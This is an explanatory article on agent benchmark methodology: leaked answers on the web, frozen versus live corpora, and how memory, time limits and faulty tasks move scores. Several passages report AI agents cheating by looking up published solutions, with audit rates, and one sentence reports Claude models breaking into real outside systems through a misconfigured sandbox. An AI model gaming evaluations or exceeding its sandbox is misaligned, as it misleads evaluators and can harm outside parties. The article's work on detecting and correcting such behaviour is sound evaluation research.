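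Other sites may also have leaked answers. When the researchers limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with the full web. The excluded pages may have included both copied questions and legitimate sources, and the date filter was imperfect because some pages have no date. On GPQA, scores changed little under any of the restrictions, even with search switched off, so most of the agents' correct answers there did not depend on the web.

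### Three grades of leak

A search result from Hugging Face doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer, so Wang and colleagues examined what the retrieved pages contained. They divided leaks into three grades and measured each grade on the six medical question sets they ran with and without search.

The mildest grade, benchmark metadata leakage, means that the search results include a web address that suggests a benchmark or an exam site. The detector checks addresses against a list of patterns, such as dataset names, Hugging Face, GitHub and flashcard sites. The list also includes the words "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could match.

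In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. The detector finds the longest run of text that the page and the question share and divides its length by the question's length. A value near 1 means the page contains almost the whole question.

Explicit answer leakage means that the retrieved text contains the question together with its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the text and flags it only if it repeats long stretches of the question word for word and gives the correct answer with them. A similar case with a patient of a different age doesn't count.

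Wang and colleagues checked this last detector by hand. On MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real. On part of Medbullets, all the flagged leaks were real, and the detector found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified. But it flagged only ten leaks in all of Medbullets, so 83.3% must mean 5 out of 6 or 10 out of 12, which is too few to show how many leaks it misses in general.

The table gives the results for Tongyi DeepResearch. The last column compares the agent's answer at the turn of the leak with its answer one turn later.

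| Question set | Questions | With a suspicious address | With an explicit answer | Accuracy at the leak → next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 34 (2.7%) | 7.7% → 89.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 42 (7.7%) | 17.9% → 82.1% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 507 (24.3%) | 19.3% → 79.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 23 (0.9%) | 8.0% → 48.0% |
| HLE | 149 | 48.3% | 3 (2.0%) | 20.0% → 100% |
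| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 9 (3.0%) | 0% → 80.0% |

Suspicious web addresses are common, but explicit answers are rare except on MedMCQA. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums have been copying such questions for years.

The jumps in the last column are partly an artefact, because the researchers counted a turn without an answer as wrong. An agent in the middle of a search often has no answer yet, so the first figure is low even for questions it would have solved anyway. The second figure can also be too low, because websites sometimes list the options in a different order, and the agent may first choose the wrong one and correct itself a turn or two later.

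Final answers are therefore more informative. The agent answered between 95% and 98% of the leaked questions correctly on MedQA, MMLU and MedMCQA. On MedXpertQA it answered 17 of 23 (74%) correctly, which contradicts the paper's claim of over 95% accuracy regardless of difficulty. The agent scored only about 40% on the MedXpertQA questions without a detected leak, so the leaked answers probably helped.

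The two milder grades of leak did not reliably help the agent. On MedMCQA, it answered 62% of the questions correctly when it had found the wording without the answer, compared with 87% overall. But finding the wording was often a step towards finding the answer. On most of the sets, once the agent had found the wording, an explicit leak was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely at each later turn.

### How much can the leaks add to a score?

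Wang and colleagues state that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, and they attribute the maximum to HLE. A simple calculation shows that the explicit leaks they detected can't account for this. Let p be the share of questions with a leaked answer, a the accuracy on those questions, and b what the accuracy on them would have been without the leak. Then

inflation = p × (a − b).

The inflation can't exceed p, since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0. On HLE, the agent found an explicit answer to 3 of the 149 questions, so these leaks can add at most 3/149, or 2.0 points, to its score. They add that much only if the agent would have missed all three questions without them.

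The 4% appears to come from a different comparison. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 without a suspicious address, a difference of 4.0 points. But questions that lead an agent to suspicious addresses may be easier or harder than the others. Accuracy on those 77 questions and on the other 72 differs by only 8.4 points, with a standard error of about 7, so chance could explain the whole gap.

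The results on MedMCQA show that this subtraction is unreliable. The agent scored 87.3% on the full set and 90.2% on the questions without a suspicious address, which would imply that contamination lowered its score by 2.9 points on the benchmark where it found the most answers. The blocking experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares scores on the same questions with and without the leak.

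On MedXpertQA, the detected leaks can add at most 0.9 points, so they explain little of the 12-point gain from search.

MedMCQA is probably where leaks added the most, although nobody has measured b there. If the agent would have done as well on the leaked questions as on those without an explicit leak, b is 84.7% and the inflation is

0.243 × (94.9 − 84.7) ≈ 2.5 points.

If the model would have done only as well on the leaked questions as it did on the whole set without search, b is 72.5% and the inflation is 5.4 points. Leaks would then explain between a sixth and just over a third of the 14.9-point gain from search. The true share could fall outside this range if the leaked questions were unusually easy or hard. The paper's 4% is therefore too high for the explicit leaks on HLE and may be too low for MedMCQA.

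### Why unequal leaks distort comparisons

Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial research systems. These systems list the pages they visited but do not show their full search, so the researchers compared the pages with the questions and checked the matches by hand.

| System | Questions with the answer on a visited page | Score without search | Score with search |
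|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | not available | 87% |

Gemini visited a page containing the answer for 60 questions, but it got 97 questions right without search, so search could correct at most three wrong answers. Its lead over Step was 5 points without search and 6 with it. Leaks therefore explain little of Gemini's lead, even though the two models' leak rates were very different.

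Leaked answers would matter far more on a benchmark that the systems found hard. Suppose two agents would each score 25% without leaks, both on the leaked questions and on the rest, and always copy a leaked answer when they find one. Copying then replaces a wrong answer with a right one three times out of four. If the first agent finds answers to 4% of the questions and the second to 1%, their scores rise to 28% and 25.75%. Leaks raise the scores by less than 2 points on average, but the first agent now leads by 2.25 points without being any better.

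In general, leaks change the gap between agents A and B by

p_A(a_A − b_A) − p_B(a_B − b_B),

and only this difference biases the comparison. Even equal leak rates don't always cancel out, because a weaker agent has more wrong answers to correct. Suppose both agents find the answers to 10% of the questions and always copy them. If one would otherwise score 80% and the other 40%, the first gains 2 points and the second gains 6. The leaks shrink the gap between them from 40 points to 36.

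Leak rates depend partly on the search service. Wang and colleagues suggest that Step found fewer answers because its search focuses more on Chinese pages, and that Valyu found none because it draws on selected sources such as PubMed, the database of medical papers. They then gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts. It found leaked answers to 78% of them according to the paper's main text, but 65 out of 100 according to an appendix. A doctor with the same question might also look up the abstract, so it is debatable whether all of these cases should count as contamination.

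In 2025, Han and colleagues found a similar difference between products. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Blocking Hugging Face would have lowered the Perplexity agents' scores and barely changed the others'.

Giving every model the same search tool removes this difference in access, but models may still use the tool differently. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) ran 22 models in one harness on 23 computer security tasks and flagged 37.1% of the successful runs, mostly because the model had looked for published solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 tasks, but the researchers flagged 11 of Opus's passes and 4 of GPT-5.5's. Counting only unflagged passes would put GPT-5.5 ahead by 15 to 8.

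That count would be misleading too. When the instructions prohibited looking up solutions, Opus passed 20 tasks with no flags and GPT-5.5 passed 17. Opus could evidently solve most of the tasks without looking up solutions, but had done so when the instructions didn't prohibit it. The models attempted each task once under each set of instructions, and the researchers estimate that a repeat could differ by about four tasks, so the three-task difference doesn't show which model is better.

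Other audits have found much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman at CAISI report that various kinds of cheating succeeded in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs. Rates of cheating on tasks also differ widely between current models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

### Finding leaks in the transcripts

Text matching takes little compute and catches exact copies, but it misses reworded questions. A language model can recognise more kinds of leak, though it may overlook one in a long transcript. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewer missed more cases in transcripts of over 100 messages. They therefore added an automatic search for suspicious patterns and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

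CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewer models that flag too much, then refining their instructions after people check the flags. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution to each task, because they could then distinguish an unusual but legitimate solution from a copied one. CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewers to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes.

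Careful reviewers can miss leaks, and a better detector can change a score months after publication. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector flagged three more cases. In March it lowered the model's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73%, also because of three cases. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp score from 74.72% to 74.01% because of nine cases. Han and colleagues had recommended BrowseComp over HLE and GPQA for testing search agents, but the answers to a benchmark designed for search can evidently leak too.

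These checks all require a full transcript. If a commercial product shows only its final report and a list of pages, an outside auditor can check whether those pages contain the answer today, but not what the agent read or when it settled on its answer. Such a product may have a low measured leak rate partly because auditors can see so little of what the agent did.

### Correcting the score

An evaluator who finds leaked answers can mark them wrong, drop the questions or run them again with the leaking pages blocked. The first two corrections need no new runs. Applied to the results of Wang and colleagues, they give these scores:

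| Treatment of explicit leaks | HLE, 3 leaks in 149 questions | MedMCQA, 507 leaks in 2,089 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.8% | 87.3% |
| Marked wrong | 22.8% | 64.1% |
| Dropped | 23.3% | 84.7% |

The choice changes the score by half a point on HLE and by more than 20 points on MedMCQA. Marking the leaked questions wrong gives a score 8 points below what the agent achieved without search, so this correction clearly penalizes the agent for questions it could have answered anyway. The penalty may still make sense if the rules prohibited looking up answers, but the score then partly measures whether the agent followed the rules.

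Dropping leaked questions is gentler, but it makes agents harder to compare. If each agent loses only its own leaked questions, their scores cover different sets. If the evaluator drops every question that leaked to any agent, a single agent with many leaks can remove much of the benchmark. In the MedQA comparison, dropping the questions that leaked to Gemini would alone have left 40 of the 100. The remaining questions may also be unrepresentative, since popular exam questions are more likely to have copies online.

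Rerunning the affected questions with the leaking pages blocked comes closest to measuring b. Anthropic did this for the multi-agent BrowseComp runs of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its detector flagged 11 problems for each model. With the leaks blocked, Opus still solved 8 of its 11 and Sonnet 5 of its 11. Marking all 22 answers wrong would therefore have overcorrected considerably, since the models got 13 right without the leaks. For the single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, so those corrected scores are probably slightly too low.

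Blocking sites before the test takes less work than correcting scores afterwards, and every agent can face the same restrictions. But a blocklist covers only the places someone has thought of, and the answers Wang and colleagues looked for were spread across flashcard collections, homework services, forums and papers about the benchmarks. Blocking all of GitHub or Hugging Face would also remove documentation an agent might legitimately need. Han and colleagues therefore recommend several overlapping filters and an audit of the transcripts. A frozen corpus gives the evaluator more control but is less realistic than the live web.

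Private test sets keep the answers off the web. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and GAIA's organisers withhold the answers to their main test questions. This works best for newly written questions. It would not help with Medbullets, whose questions were on Twitter before researchers turned them into a benchmark. Weaker protections often fail once a dataset has spread. Some datasets contain a canary string, a marker that lets developers identify the file and exclude it from training, but Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed.

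Private questions also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check them for errors or confirm that the answers are absent from the web. The questions can also leak, because agents with live search send parts of them to search companies and published transcripts can reveal the rest. An evaluator can reduce these problems by publishing full transcripts for a small sample of the questions, as CAISI suggests, and keeping the others private.

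## Should the agent get the live web, a filtered web or a frozen copy?

Blocking sites keeps some leaked answers out of a test, but models tested on the live web are still harder to compare because pages change, developers use different search engines, and some sites refuse some agents. A frozen corpus, which is a fixed collection of stored pages, is therefore usually better for ranking models, provided that it is large and not built only around the questions. Live access is better for judging a finished product or for tasks that need current information. Turning the network off suits tasks whose solutions are already published.

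| Policy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | Current pages, real search engines, the obstacles of ordinary use | Repeatability, equal access, protection from leaked answers |
| Live web with blocked sites | Most current pages | Useful material on the blocked sites, repeatability, equal access |
| Frozen corpus | The same pages for every model, at any date | New pages, and any source that nobody stored |
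| No network | Equal conditions, no copying from the web | Documentation, literature, any test of web search |

### Three confounds of live access

Suppose an evaluator tests an older model b on one date, t₁, and a new model a on a later date, t₂. The published gap is

S(a, t₂) − S(b, t₁) = [S(a, t₂) − S(b, t₂)] + [S(b, t₂) − S(b, t₁)].

The first bracket is the difference between the two models' scores on the same web. The second is the change in model b's score between the two dates, which the evaluator can remove only by running b again.

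Case studies by Zhu and colleagues show how outdated pages can change an agent's answer. One question asks who Forbes ranked in April 2025 as the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The country is China, and the expected answer is Zhang Yiming. A live search returned a Wikipedia snippet with an older ranking, so the agent answered Zhong Shanshan. When the researchers removed the snippets, the agent had to open pages itself, and the Forbes site repeatedly blocked it. When it reached its limit of 20 steps, it answered Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate it had found in an article it could read in full.

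Reference answers can go out of date too. Another question asks for the current headmaster of the school that the president of the Philippines attended. The expected answer is Stuart McPherson, but the school has announced his successor. Once the successor takes over, an agent that finds the right name on the live web will be marked wrong.

The second confound is the search engine, which may differ between two models tested "with web search". The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) separates agents that query a search service from those that operate a browser and can read content that changes as the page runs. Different engines can also rank the same information differently. One question that Zhu and colleagues examined depends on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The benchmark's answer is based on Rochester, New York, but the live search ranked Endicott first, and the agent then looked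 for the spouse of the wrong mayor. "Hometown" could arguably mean either place. The frozen corpus avoided the problem only because it led the agent to the interpretation used in the benchmark.

Blocked and broken sites are the third confound. In the headmaster task, the school's site blocked every attempt the agent made to open it, and the agent ran out of steps. When given stored copies of two pages from the same site, the agent answered correctly. If a site allows one developer's fetch tool but blocks another's, the first developer's model gains an advantage unrelated to its ability.

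### The same tasks with live and stored pages

Zhu and colleagues also ran the web search part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and the research part of MultiAgentBench in their shared harness, first with live web access and then with stored pages.

| Tasks and model | Live | Stored | Change in points | Input tokens per task, live → stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | +34.5 | 126,900 → 16,900 |
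| BFCL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | +7.5 | 66,200 → 36,800 |
| MultiAgentBench, Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | +7.0 | 141,500 → 51,700 |
| MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | +37.7 | 181,300 → 184,400 |

All four scores rise, but by very different amounts. On BFCL, Gemini's lead over Qwen shrinks from 46.5 points to 19.5. On MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama grows from 4.3 points to 35.0. The order stays the same in both cases, but the size of the gap between the models depends on which version is used.

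Zhu and colleagues warn that these gaps do not measure how much the web's instability alone lowers scores, because the stored version also changed which pages the agents could find and how the text looked. For BFCL, the team collected the benchmark's own source pages, added pages from a simulated search and some irrelevant snippets, and had a language model summarise the text. The agents could therefore always reach the sources behind the expected answers, in a form that was quick to read.

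The token counts support the warning. Qwen averaged 4.3 steps per task in both versions but read more than seven times as much text with live access. A live Wikipedia page about the tea ran to about 13,000 characters and began with navigation menus, whereas the stored Forbes record about Zhang had 176 characters. That record puts Zhang second on an unspecified wealth ranking, so it doesn't establish that he was the richest person in China. It may have led the agent to the expected answer because it named nobody else.

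Shorter text can't explain all of the gains, since GPT-4o-mini gained the most even though it read slightly more text. To separate the causes, the researchers would also need at least a run on unedited copies of the live pages and a second live run some months later.

### How BrowseComp-Plus fixed its pages

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a frozen corpus for OpenAI's BrowseComp questions, which come with answers but no list of sources. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and asked it for web pages that support each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. The students marked the passage that supports each clue, searched for missing evidence, and noted which documents contain the answer.

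To make the search difficult, the team also collected pages that look relevant but don't help. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team took the pages that a Google search service returned for them. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words. It covers 830 of the 1,266 original questions, each with about six supporting documents.

The team dropped 137 questions because, for each, it could not download at least one page that o3 had cited. Some of the addresses did not exist, but others led to pages that are hard to download automatically. The frozen version therefore probably contains too few of the pages that cause trouble for agents on the live web.

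A frozen corpus also lets researchers edit the available evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* could remove all the supporting documents only because *BrowseComp-Plus* had labelled them. The agent must open the stored copy of a page, because the live page may have changed or disappeared. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), another research set-up with fixed pages, provides its own fetch tool for this reason.

### Changing only the search engine

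Because the pages were fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search engine while keeping the model, prompt and questions the same. One engine was BM25, a standard method that matches words and gives rare words more weight. The other, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns queries and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match texts that share no words. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

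| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | +14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | +14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | +14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | +9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | +20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | +17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | +20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | +22.4 |

Giving every model the same search engine treats them equally, but the choice of engine still affects the ranking. When the engine changes, the top three models keep their places, but Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fourth to eighth and Claude Sonnet 4 rises from eighth to fourth. The gap between these two changes by 12.8 points. If the runs are independent samples, that is more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

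Finding the right documents was the main difficulty for GPT-4.1. With all the supporting documents in its prompt, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly.

Two commercial search engines probably differ less than BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B do. But the engines' owners don't disclose enough for an outsider to estimate how much of a gap between two products comes from the search engine.

### Newer results with the same pages

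The models in the table all date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The conference version, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), appeared in July and still gives GPT-5's 55.9% and 70.1% as its headline results.

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, raised GPT-5's score with BM25 to 74.6%. They rescored the older runs with their own grader, which put GPT-5 at 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The word-matching engine in the new set-up thus did about as well as the meaning-based engine in the old one. The new set-up let the agent look further down the list of results and choose which documents to read, and it also changed BM25's settings. For each query word, BM25 gives a document the score

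IDF × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·d/L)).

IDF is larger for rarer words, f is the number of times the word appears, d is the document's length and L is the average length. The evaluator chooses k₁ and b. When k₁ is 1, a typical value, a word that appears ten times in a document of average length adds 1.8 times as much to the score as it would if it appeared once. When k₁ is 25, the value Hsu and colleagues used, it adds 7.4 times as much. Two search engines can therefore be quite different even if both use BM25 on the same corpus.

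In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8%. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reported higher scores in November. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% and 91.4% in two harnesses and 94.9% in the team's own, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B reached 87.1%. At 94.9%, GPT-5.4 missed only 42 of the 830 questions, so the benchmark has little room left to separate stronger models.

Hsu and colleagues had measured GPT-5.4 at only 73.3% on the same questions and pages. Their runs were limited to five minutes per question and used a different search method, harness and grader. A frozen corpus keeps changes in the web from affecting scores, but two teams using the same corpus can still get scores more than 20 points apart.

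### How large should a frozen corpus be?

A collection of 100,000 documents, nearly all gathered for these questions, is much easier to search than the web. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding general web pages to bring the total to 9.8 million, which is nearly a hundred times the original size, though they describe it as about ten times. They conclude that the extra pages did not change the ranking of search engines or agents. But the advantage of Qwen3-Embedding-8B over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 for one model and from 6.5 to 3.6 for the other. Both models scored below 11% throughout, so the test is weak evidence about strong agents.

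In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic corpus of 553 million documents, which Nvidia had assembled for training models, independently of any benchmark. But a general collection may lack the evidence for a particular question. Only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, some of them reworded, remained after strict checks that the corpus supported every clue.

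On those 80 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% with search and 52.5% without tools, so freezing the pages doesn't remove the influence of what the model already knows. Vuong and colleagues used an earlier set of 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same large corpus. GPT-5.4's best score on that set was 68.4%, compared with 94.9% on the full benchmark. The standard error for 57 questions is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but the 57 questions may be harder than average.

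A benchmark can also combine stored and live pages. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asks agents to make predictions as of a past date, so they must not see anything published later. When an agent requests ten results, five come from an archive of pages captured before that date. The other five are the top live results, minus any that fail a check for later information. The live results can include pages the archive lacks, but they change over time and, unlike the archived pages, can leak later information if the check misses it.

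### An open internet or no network at all

Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 command-line tasks, gives agents open access to the internet because the team believes agents show their capabilities best with their full set of tools. The team tells agents not to look for solutions or hints online and calls this instruction "surprisingly effective", but gives no figures. A similar instruction worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in the security tests by Kouremetis and colleagues.

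An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and solutions can appear online after a benchmark's release. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them because they had public solutions. Two tasks out of 74 are worth 2.7 points, and the top two entries on version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, were only 0.6 points apart. Copying the public solutions could therefore have reversed their order, although there is no evidence that it did.

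The Terminal-Bench team now requires new runs and assigns a new major version number whenever the tasks or the agent's environment change. This prevents people from comparing scores on different tasks. The version number doesn't reflect changes to the web, so two runs of version 4.0 made six months apart will have the same label even if someone posted a solution in between.

*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, November 2026) instead runs the agent in a container with the necessary software installed and the network disabled. Its twelve problems come from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience, and include classifying supernovae and recovering the parameters of simulated brain activity. The researchers argue that internet access would turn problems with published solutions into retrieval exercises. They chose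 only problems with a known solution. Each problem's expert score comes from reproducing a published method, so an agent with internet access could look for that method's code. Many of the datasets are also public, so it might find the correct answers for the data that the graders withhold.

One objection to disabling the network is that postdoctoral researchers read the literature, so a test without it measures an unusual kind of scientific work. Models can also still recall published methods, which favours those that learned more of them in training. As a compromise, Avanesyan and colleagues offer a small local library of papers and notes for eight of the problems, but all their published results come from agents without it. Even without the library, at least one model's average score beat the expert reference on seven of the twelve problems. On predicting how simulated brains respond to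 stimulation, the best average was 0.31, compared with 0.715 for the reference. Running that problem with and without the library would show how much of the shortfall comes from missing literature.

Both choices suit their tasks. People working at a command line normally consult documentation and download software, and most of the Terminal-Bench tasks had no public solution to copy. The science problems have published solutions by design, so telling the agent not to look for them would also rule out much of the relevant literature. Network policy also affects safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes security tests in which a misconfigured sandbox let Claude models break into real outside systems.

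## How far do memory, time limits and chance move the scores?

Two evaluators can test the same model with the same harness and network access and still get scores several points apart. In a sandbox, the evaluator's computer runs the agent's programs, so its memory and speed affect whether the agent can finish, whereas in a closed-book test it only passes text back and forth. The agent also behaves a little differently on each run, and on a benchmark with fewer than a hundred tasks, a few lucky runs can change the order of the leading models.

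### When a container runs out of memory

A server usually reserves some memory for each container and sets a maximum that the container can use. If the agent's programs exceed the maximum, even for a moment, the server kills them or the whole container. A shortage of processor time only slows every command, but the run may then reach its time limit before the agent finishes.

Anthropic noticed the memory problem when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, on Google's cloud. Its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and infrastructure errors affected up to 6% of the tasks (Segato, 2026, *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*). Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processor power. Anthropic had reserved exactly that amount for each container and capped usage there, which left no room for a brief spike. The leaderboard's sandbox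 provider let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same, and published the results in February 2026. The table shows three of the settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
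| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | about 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The 2-point rise could easily be due to chance, but the 6-point rise probably isn't.

Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevents errors. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by only about 2, because most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by nearly 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of this gain.

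Segato's explanation is that plentiful memory lets the agent use methods that would otherwise be impossible. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a standard set of large Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under the strict setting the container runs out of memory during the installation. A model that writes the mathematics itself, using only Python's built-in library, avoids this problem. The memory setting can therefore change which of two models scores higher, as well as raise or lower both scores.

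The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. Anthropic had an agent attempt 227 problems from SWE-bench, which involve repairing faults in existing software, ten times each and raised the memory to as much as five times the baseline. The score rose by 1.54 points, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it did not rigorously test other developers' models.

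### How much headroom to allow

Segato recommends that benchmarks specify the reserve and the ceiling separately, and set the ceiling at the highest level that changes scores by no more than the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this was about three times the recommended amount. He also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings.

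Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, used a different rule when they repaired the same benchmark. Where a task had too few resources, they aimed to provide at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the checking program needed. This ensures that at least one method can solve the task and keeps the task close to what its author intended, but an equally valid method that needs more resources may still not fit.

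Tight memory limits can be justified, because many real machines are small and writing programs that use little memory is a useful skill. But a benchmark meant to test this skill should tell the agent how much memory it has. Otherwise the score depends partly on whether a model's usual first approach fits within an undisclosed limit.

### Time limits

Extra time can change scores even more than extra memory. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. These figures exclude runs spoiled by infrastructure faults, about 27% of the original total. The grader still checked whatever the agent had left behind when time ran out, and 11.8% of the runs that reached the limit passed.

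The researchers then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the original time limit. Under the original limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in a plainer harness called Terminus-2. The longer limit closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of Codex's apparent advantage was therefore speed. The smaller open models also solved more tasks as the limit grew, but then levelled off well below the stronger ones.

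A time limit also makes scores depend on how fast the service runs the model. In 15 minutes, an agent can write at most 45,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 135,000 at 150 per second. Segato mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the servers are busier at some hours, but Anthropic had not measured this.

In September 2025, a company called OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that seemed to take first place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The company had changed the time limits, apparently without realising that this made its score incomparable with the others. Terminal-Bench (2025) compared this to giving one student more time in an exam.

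For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample headroom, then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5. The longer limit makes the benchmark a better test of what an agent can eventually do, but an agent that needs seven hours to solve a task now gets the same credit as one that needs twenty minutes.

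### Faults in the tasks

More memory and time don't help if the task itself is faulty. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though its creators had reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and had tried to cheat their own tests. One AI agent collected evidence from user reports and past runs, another proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and a third challenged the proposal and ran the reference solution, but people made the final decisions.

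In 16 of the tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve had broken or changed since release because they depended on software packages, websites or other outside material. Eight had problems with their resources or environment. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

The team published the repaired tasks as version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Pass rates changed a lot on five tasks. On one of them, polyglot-c-py, the pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% after the team repaired a test that had been rejecting valid solutions. Some repairs made tasks harder. The pass rate on overfull-hbox fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the team fixed a check that had been accepting wrong output.

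The largest gain for any one agent was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, according to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release note. The typical gain was much smaller, at about 4.2 points, based on adding up the published changes in pass rate for the 28 tasks and dividing by all 89 tasks. The five tasks with the largest gains, about 6% of the total, account for 3.4 of those points. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had earlier found an effect of similar size. Its repairs to the task environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, according to Buchanan and colleagues.

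The ranking hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958. If dᵢ is the number of places that agent i moved, and no agents tie, the correlation for 19 agents is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₉²) / (19 × (19² − 1)).

A value of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. The largest move was three places. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, since the agents' results would vary between runs even on unchanged tasks.

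The repairs therefore matter more for claims about how much an agent can do than for claims about which agent is better. A version 2.0 score, read as the share of such work an agent can do, might have been wrong by as much as 12 points. The error differed between agents, and the two weakest were less accurate on version 2.1 than on 2.0. A claim that one agent beats another was fairly safe if their scores were far apart. But a correlation across 19 agents of very different ability is weak evidence for the order of agents with similar scores, and buyers are usually choosing between those.

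### Version numbers for benchmarks

Terminal-Bench version numbers have three parts. When the first number changes, as in version 4.0, evaluators must run the agents again. When the second changes, for example because a test was too strict, they can keep the agents' old work but must grade it again. When the third changes, for example because the documentation was corrected, old results remain valid.

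Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has saved the files each agent produces and checked them in a separate container, so old work can be graded again. Regrading is far cheaper than running the agents again, and it removes one source of chance from the comparison because the work being graded is exactly the same.

### The same agent on another day

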